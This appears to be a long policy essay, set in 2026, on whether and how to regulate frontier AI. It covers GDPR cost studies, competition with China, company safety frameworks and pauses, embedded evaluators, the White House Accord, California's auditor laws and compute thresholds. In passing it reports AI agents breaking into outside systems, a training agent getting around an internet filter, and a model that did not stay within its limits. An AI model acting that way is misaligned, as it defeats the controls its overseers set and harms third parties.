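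The worry about who writes the rules is reasonable, but leaving development unregulated doesn't solve it. If no legislature sets safety standards for frontier developers, the standards are left entirely to the developers. Companies also don't always want the rules that critics say would protect them. OpenAI lobbied against California's frontier statute before the legislature passed it, which would be odd if the statute favoured OpenAI.

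### What Europe's data protection law cost

The best evidence on what technology regulation costs comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews the literature and finds that most studies, though not all, report harm to firms. Profits and venture funding fell, fewer new firms entered the market, and small firms suffered more than large ones. Johnson explains that the numbers are uncertain because the law covers most of Europe and many foreign companies that serve Europeans, so economists struggle to find comparable firms that it didn't affect.

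Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked the availability of 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store each quarter from 2016 to 2019. About a third left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a given time fell almost as steeply, which suggests that the law also deterred apps people wanted. Developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps roughly halves the number of hits. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

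A response from the University of Oxford (2022) disputes that the GDPR caused apps to disappear from Google's store. Google had announced in December 2017 that developers would have to update old apps, and then carried out the first large purge in the store's history. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day at the end of March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which also served Europeans, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, similar to its earlier losses.

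This objection is serious for the figure on departing apps, but less so for the figure on new ones. In the data Janßen and colleagues obtained from Apple's store, the number of new apps also halved, which a purge by Google cannot explain. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law probably reduced the supply of new apps, but it covered both stores, so neither can be used to tell what would have happened without it.

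Investment is the other much-studied outcome. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares venture deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. A summary by the journal's publisher, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2021), reports, as the main result, 26.1% fewer deals a month in the EU relative to the United States. The gap was 30.3% for companies up to three years old and about 31% for those that depended most on data.

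The decline is relative, so the number of European deals need not have fallen by a quarter. The method would also show a decline if European deals had stayed level while American ones boomed, and its estimate of the GDPR's effect would include the effects of anything else that happened to European technology companies in 2018. The data end less than a year after the law took effect, and the effect was already smaller in the second six months than in the first.

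A later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), deals with part of this problem by also comparing industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use little. A shock that hit every European industry equally would then cancel out. The paper still found a relative decline of 19.2%, but in a narrower group of deals, those with American but no European investors. Some of the missing money may have gone to companies elsewhere.

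Established firms seem to have lost much less. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) studied 276,638 firms with patents, all based outside the EU, from 2011 to 2020. Profits fell by 2.1% at technology firms more exposed to European consumers, but sales did not fall. Smaller firms bore most of the burden, and the effect faded after about a year. Frey and Presidente do not insist that the GDPR caused the fall in profits, since firms that sell to Europe may differ in ways they could not observe.

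*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) is the most relevant study for the capture argument. It recorded which outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites used 15% fewer of these vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. The fall in vendor use was temporary, according to Johnson's review.

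Little of this evidence applies directly to a rule for a few very large companies. The GDPR covers a hobbyist with one app as well as Google, and most of the measured damage fell on small and young firms, which a frontier statute can exempt. The GDPR also restricts the use of personal data, which many of those firms sold or used to target advertising. A duty to publish test results would not deprive a frontier developer of a comparable source of income. For large firms, the closest comparison is probably the small, short-lived fall in profits.

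Two effects might still apply to frontier rules. Investors who disliked legal uncertainty in 2018 may hesitate to fund a company that hopes to reach the frontier. And a rule that delayed a frontier model would also delay the many businesses, large and small, that build their products on such models. None of these studies measures that kind of delay. They also provide little evidence about benefits, because privacy is hard to price, and it would be even harder to count a catastrophe that a frontier rule prevented.

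### Competition with China

The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and the main rival was China. The fear is that regulation would let China catch up. If American companies are six months ahead and each new model has to wait six months for a licence, they lose their lead, and the most capable models may then come from companies that answer to the Chinese government. American safety rules wouldn't bind those companies, so America would have given up its advantage without making the world safer.

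Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that regulation has slowed AI in either country. American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them without any obvious effect on the race. They also argue that a country which adopts unsafe AI mostly hurts itself, so it has its own reasons to be careful. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants, because an accident would hurt the people living nearby.

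This second point is strong when applied to a hospital that buys a bad diagnostic program, but much weaker when applied to a frontier developer's tests. The agent that entered the Australian government's Medicare website belonged to an American company. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their comparison excludes military AI and cyberattacks on foreign countries, which many people who worry about China have in mind.

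A better answer is to ask how much each rule would delay development. A report that occupies a few employees for a month while the engineers keep working doesn't shorten the six-month lead. A security requirement may protect the lead by making it harder for a foreign government to steal a finished model instead of training its own. The argument is strong against a licence with a long wait. It is also strong against any slowdown that binds only American companies, which is why the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for an international effort.

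Chinese companies are regulated too. Since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. These rules mostly concern political content rather than catastrophic risk, so they do not make Chinese models safe in the sense American legislators care about. But they do mean that an American company required to file a safety report has Chinese rivals that must file paperwork too.

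### Rules that outlast their assumptions

Legislators who write rules early must guess what the technology will become. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, criticises attempts to make law "future-proof" and argues that the instinct to legislate is usually stronger than the reasons for doing so. Experts are often wrong about things much simpler than AI. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock note that forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off for more than a decade, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year.

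A wrong guess does more damage once it is law, because companies organise themselves around it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can "prematurely freeze" business models and product categories. For example, a law might class all AI in insurance as high-risk, even though one insurer uses it to reject claims and another only uses it to read scanned forms. A law that only separates "fully automated" decisions from all others gives companies no reason to develop better forms of human oversight.

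The EU's AI Act is an example of a wrong guess about how AI would develop. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their uses and had no chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and legislators had to add such a chapter before they adopted the Act in 2024. This supports the warning about early drafting but not the policy of regulating only uses, since the list of uses turned out to be incomplete.

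Bad early rules can be undone, though often with some loss. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon, restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor tell this story as a warning against extraordinary intervention.

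Early rules can even help an industry. The two cite small drones, whose legal position in America was unclear until the Federal Aviation Administration issued rules in 2016, after which registrations rose rapidly. They call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, and say that their examples of frozen categories support flexible rules rather than no rules.

Waiting also fixes assumptions, as it did in the Californian gold fields. If frontier developers spend a decade building their businesses around secret testing, a legislature that later wants openness will be under pressure to confirm what they already do. What a legislature enacts early matters more than the date, and a duty to report is a safer first guess than a licence because it can be repealed without having stopped any product.

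### Opponents in 2026

President Trump has come closest to rejecting every rule for frontier AI, at least in what he says. By mid-September 2026 he had dismissed calls for guardrails, saying the only one AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, as CBS News and the Associated Press reported.

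A president can act faster than Congress, but he cannot respond to an accident he has not heard about, and the next president may be less strong or less smart. Trump has also been less absolute in practice than in his slogans. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The act restricts a use of AI and leaves the development of models alone.

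Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has taken a narrower position. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a model. The delay is some evidence that a company can be careful without being forced, but it doesn't show that every competitor would do the same, or that Meta would do it again if a rival were about to overtake it. The remark also doesn't show that Zuckerberg opposes all frontier rules, since someone can reject an industry-wide slowdown and still accept audits or reports.

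Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants some binding rules but advises governments to "intervene as surgically as possible". Lawfare, a website on law and security, applies this principle to criticize many state laws and bills as far from surgical. Someone could agree with both and still want a short federal law on disclosure.

In *Frontier Panic*, an essay in the magazine *Palladium*, the geographer Stephanie Wakefield (2026) objects on cultural grounds. She thinks AI has replaced climate change as the catastrophe that experts cite to claim the right to set limits for everyone else. Sanders and Schneier complain that the word "frontier" makes AI sound like open land, but Wakefield has the opposite complaint, that since 2023 safety advocates have turned the frontier from a place open to experiment into a fenced-off danger zone. She concedes that the government helped build the old frontier, and she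 wants the state to support exploration without supervising it closely.

Wakefield is right that some people use fear to gain authority, and that a danger nobody has observed is easy to exaggerate. But her essay opens with the attack on Hugging Face, which did happen, and then compares talk of rogue models to speculation about Miami being underwater. Much of what annoys her is also not law. She objects to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos and to a chatbot that refuses to discuss basic biology, but both were decisions by a private company, and companies could still make such decisions if frontier development were left unregulated.

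## Can the companies' own commitments take the place of law?

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos although no statute required it to. Frontier developers have published their own rules for such decisions since 2023. If those rules were good and developers always followed them, a frontier statute would add little except paperwork.

### From a test to a decision

A safety framework is supposed to tie a developer's decisions to its test results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated "High" makes known ways of causing such harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model, such as GPT-6 Astra, creates new ways to cause such harm, so its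 safeguards must start during development.

According to Reuters, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls while the Critical rating was still a possibility. The version it later released refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

The framework seems to have changed what OpenAI did with Astra. But OpenAI assigns the ratings itself and can rewrite the framework when it likes. The 2025 version lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it will not add much to the overall risk.

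### Promises and scores

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments at the White House, including promises to test models before release, let outsiders look for flaws, and protect their models' parameters from theft. Nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework by February 2025 and state what level of risk it considered intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

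*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores what the sixteen companies had made public against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their parameters, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. A company that protects its parameters well but says nothing about it publicly would also score zero, so these figures partly measure openness. But outsiders who have only the public record cannot tell whether a company that discloses nothing is protecting its parameters, which is a weakness of the commitments themselves.

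Another study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), graded twelve of the frameworks that followed Seoul against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practices from all the other frameworks would still have scored only 52%. Almost no framework gave a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named the capability at which the company would stop development. The criteria are strict, and a company can be safer than its documents suggest, but the missing items are close to what the companies had promised in Seoul. Both studies appeared in 2025, so neither covers the events of 2026.

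### Why a company might not pause alone

Suppose two developers each have a new model whose safeguards are not ready. Each can pause for six months or continue. The table shows how one company would score each outcome, given its profits and its worry about an accident. The other company's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 4 | 0 |
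| The company continues | 3 | 2 |

The company does better by pausing if its rival pauses (4 rather than 3) and by continuing if its rival continues (2 rather than 0). Both companies would prefer that they both pause, but they may both continue because neither trusts the other. With these numbers, a company should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. This is harder with more rivals. If there are five, and each is 90% likely to pause independently of the others, the chance that all five will pause is only 59%.

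In this example, the companies could solve the problem without a law if someone both trusted could confirm that each had stopped. But suppose that continuing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the company that finishes first wins most of the customers. Then each company does better by continuing whatever its rival does, so confirming that the rival has stopped doesn't help. A fine could still work. A 3-point fine for continuing would change the bottom row to 2 and −1, and each company would pause.

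Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth. In February 2026, Anthropic behaved as though its choice depended on its rivals. It dropped a pledge in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy adds regular risk reports, but a pledge that lapses when a rival catches up fails in the situation where people most wanted it. The change is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had promised in Seoul, which nobody could enforce.

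### The pauses of 2026

A few months later, both companies did stop some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the pause lasted two weeks and affected the latest models. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cyber tests run by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

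OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident that it had better safeguards. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

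OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for self-restraint. The company found the problem in its own tests and gave up a product launch over it, though no American law required it to and outsiders might never have known. The September pause also counts in its favour, since it was broad and had no fixed end. The August pauses are weaker evidence, because they were short and came after the company's models had attacked somebody else.

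The two-company example would lead us to expect that OpenAI would not pause alone, but it did. Its rivals did not wait. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI probably paused because more break-ins would have been expensive for OpenAI itself, which faced investigations and the prospect of lawsuits and new statutes. If so, the pauses show that a company will stop when the danger threatens its own business. They are poor evidence of what it would do if most of the harm fell on other people, or if no legislature or prosecutor were watching.

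### Outsiders inside the companies

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. The last two steps need partners, but Anthropic committed on its own to using outside evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reported that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed the call for a slowdown.

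Anthropic carried out its part within about a month. It gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may tell the public that it removed something and whether it thought the request was justified.

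These are good terms, much better than those of an ordinary audit contract. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get teams of inspectors with decades of experience, and that six people cannot read everything a frontier developer produces. A bigger flaw in the comparison is that a bank cannot ask its inspectors to leave.

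Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator was less reassuring. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic would pay for the work directly. Anthropic's own proposal for a law on independent evaluation, published in June, said that an evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer, as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on auditors. Accenture would have trouble meeting that standard, because it earns money from selling Anthropic's products with Anthropic. The analysis also quotes a June essay by Amodei, the executive who has done most for voluntary oversight, which treats such oversight as insufficient and asks for "more serious and binding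 regulation of AI", including compulsory testing by outsiders.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company investigating whether training gave models any incentive to work secretly against OpenAI, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

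thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Altman had promised to match Anthropic's employee-level access. What OpenAI actually offered was "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen to suit each assessment. This criticism seems right, although OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and could widen the access later.

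The evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Either way, employees deciding whether to tell an evaluator something will probably think of those dismissals.

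Another difficulty is that an evaluator has reasons to go easy on a company it relies on for access, computing and future invitations. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. None of this shows that METR went easy on OpenAI, and its report was not flattering.

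### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed a two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it too.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks each company for four layers of protection:

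- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and that stop it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board that receives everybody's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

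The accord covers training as well as release, so it would have applied to the July test. It repeats some of what companies promised at the White House in 2023, when they agreed to let outsiders test their models. The board committee is a more useful addition because it lets an auditor complain to people who do not run the project.

Nobody can enforce the accord, because it creates no legal duties, sets no penalties and names no regulator to receive complaints. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). General law might help a little, since a company that falsely told customers it had hired an independent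 auditor could face a deception claim. But a company would avoid such a claim if it hired an undemanding auditor and described the arrangement accurately.

That second possibility is the main weakness of the text. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. An audit firm could help a developer design its controls and then certify them, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of its review. Desai's company sells accredited audits, so she benefits if the standards require accreditation. Her point is still correct, and financial auditors have detailed rules on independence for much the same reason.

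On 3 December, officials met the signatories and agreed on some dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January too. The dates are progress because they make failure easier to see. But each company's own board will judge its compliance, and the White House announced no consequence for missing a date.

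### Private certifiers with legal backing

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes a middle course between these promises and ordinary regulation. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify frontier developers. Participation would be voluntary. Developers that took part would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise demands, and in return the law would protect them from tort claims, such as negligence, over their customers' misuse of their models.

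If a criminal used a certified developer's model to write software that shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal, but it could not sue the developer for carelessly allowing the misuse. If the model had instead broken into the hospital during one of the developer's own tests, the protection as Ball describes it would not apply, because no customer would have misused the model. The protection would also not block claims under consumer-protection and civil-rights law.

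Ball prefers private bodies because he doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough. Several bodies could compete on price, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They would supervise companies rather than individual models, since developers change their models almost weekly. Ball notes that some legal thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability in later stages of training. A private body could also pass safety information between rival companies that would risk breaking antitrust law if they shared it directly.

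Whether a developer joins depends on how much it fears being sued. A developer that expects misuse claims to cost $50 million a year will join if certification costs $20 million. If a few court victories then reduce the expected claims to $5 million, it will leave, and the public will lose the supervision. The risk of a catastrophe changes this calculation less than one might hope, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth.

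Victims would bear the cost of the bargain. The hospital could no longer sue a wealthy developer, only a criminal who probably has no money. The bargain may be fair if certification prevents enough attacks, but nobody has measured whether it would.

Competition between certifiers could also make them lenient. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, of which government oversight would be the most important. But officials would need to know enough about frontier AI to tell a good certifier from a lax one. If they lack that knowledge, as supporters of private governance often say, they will struggle to oversee the certifiers too.

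### What California enacted

California considered a law very like Ball's plan and passed a much weaker one. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, sponsored the bill, SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a version in which private bodies chosen by the attorney general would certify AI models, and certification would protect developers from civil claims. The legislature then reduced the protection in stages, as the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

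| Version of SB 813 | Effect if somebody sues the developer over an injury or damage |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence to the claim |
| Later draft | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless the claimant proves otherwise |
| As enacted, September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case |

The final version addresses Ball's point about victims by leaving their claims intact. But it also removes most of the reason for developers to volunteer, because they could probably have shown a court a favourable audit without the statute. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but says the meaning of that phrase is unclear.

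Under the Act, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. They may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. The Act does not require developers to hire one. On 24 August, the legislature dropped a planned state commission and its safety standards. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed those changes but still thought it was too early for a single state to create its own framework. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, according to KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité*.

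AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on the same day, imposes legal requirements on auditors rather than developers. From 2029, it bans unregistered people from selling or carrying out "covered" audits, which check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, audit a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The state can remove those who break the rules from the register and refer them to the attorney general, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). These rules cover much of what the White House Accord leaves out. But an evaluation of whether a model could help somebody build a weapon might not count as a covered audit unless a state law requires the relevant controls.

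Newsom ordered the agency on 18 September to work faster. It must publish the criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). He also asked a panel of four experts for stronger measures. Under their recommendations, which he released on 18 November, the state would largely abandon the voluntary approach. It would set baseline standards and require developers to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A draft bill in Congress would similarly require large frontier developers to hire verification organizations licensed by the federal government, according to DLA Piper (2026).

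The California panel also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, which might otherwise stop working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the state assigned auditors, they could publish unwelcome findings without risking their next contract.

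## What do the frontier AI laws require, and whom do they cover?

California's voluntary scheme for auditors supplements a compulsory law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), which has applied to frontier developers since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has had rules for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. In all four, the first test for coverage is the amount of computation used to train a model.

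### Counting the compute

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

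6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is close to the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024. The EU presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, so its rules would cover this model. The three American statutes start at 10^26 operations, well above this model's total. To cross that threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

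The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers include an annex on estimating compute from either the model's design or the hardware. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example of each. In the first, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which matches the formula. In the second, a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s took 6.5 × 10^23 operations. That implies about 490 trillion operations a second for each chip, roughly half of its theoretical maximum. An outsider who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, can make the second kind of estimate without knowing the model's design.

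The American statutes also count any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer does after the original training run, which should keep the laws from missing reasoning models the way some earlier thresholds did.

### Revenue

How much the American laws require of a developer depends on revenue as well as compute. In all three states, a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory owned by a large company is treated as large. The EU has no revenue test for its extra duties. The table applies the rules to four invented developers.

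| Largest model | Annual revenue | EU AI Act | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 operations | $10 billion | Basic duties | None |
| 3.6 × 10^25 operations | $10 billion | Basic and systemic-risk duties | None |
| 2 × 10^26 operations | $100 million | Basic and systemic-risk duties | Lighter duties |
| 2 × 10^26 operations | $10 billion | Basic and systemic-risk duties | Full duties |

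The EU's basic duties apply to models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. Their developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

The three American statutes require little of smaller frontier developers. A developer with $100 million in revenue, for example, must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and supported languages. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk. The main penalty clause in each statute mentions only large frontier developers, so none sets a fine for a smaller company that ignores these duties.

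New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. A well-funded company with little revenue could have had full duties under the original test, but now has only the light ones.

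### What a compute threshold misses

Critics of compute thresholds usually object that they measure the resources used to train a model, while legislators care about what the model can do. A company can use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model on poor data, and the law will treat it as a frontier model. But no state's frontier law will apply to a dangerous model specialised in biology if its developer trained it with a fraction of that compute.

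Efficient training causes the same problem for general-purpose models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them for each token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If the model had used every parameter for every token, the formula would give 6 × 10^25 operations. With 37 billion, it gives 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Yet DeepSeek reported test results close to those of the leading American models of the time.

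A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, then four years after somebody first reaches that ability with 10^26 operations, a competitor can reach it with about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper, and companies some way behind the leaders can afford to cross 10^26. The threshold then covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, while dangerous ones fall below it.

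These are good objections to relying on compute for long. They matter less today because almost any definition would cover the companies involved in the break-ins of 2026. The harder cases are a newcomer with an efficient method and a company that publishes the parameters of a model just below the compute threshold.

### Three ways to repair the threshold

The simplest fix is to change the thresholds. The European Commission must amend the EU thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and can do so without a new Act. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says it might also add thresholds. The Commission has said that the 10^25 figure is under review. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

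Another fix is to test for capability directly, which OpenAI's Lehane favours. European law already does this in principle. Article 51 asks whether a model has high impact capabilities, and training compute above a threshold only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its number of users and its access to tools. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that, in exceptional cases, the model poses no systemic risk, as Pinsent Masons explains. The state laws have no equivalent of either provision.

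Capability tests come too late to determine who has duties during training, and they also become outdated. Models improved so quickly at the British AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking puzzles that a legal threshold based on them would have needed rewriting within about a year. California's legislature seems to have had such problems in mind when it told the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that a developer can apply before training begins. A threshold based on compute fits all three preferences better than one based on capability tests.

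The remaining option is to cover companies instead of models. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research, and cover everything it builds, including small and unreleased models. The American statutes partly do this by including a revenue test, but they apply only to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a company's framework has to cover only models above that threshold. A research-spending test would be harder to avoid by training more efficiently, though a company could dispute what counts as AI research.

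The European approach looks best of those now in force. Compute makes it clear on the first day of training whether the rules apply, and the Commission can correct that classification later. This works only if the Commission has enough experts to notice mistakes.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire an outside auditor every year, and, before training a model, build in a way to shut it down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

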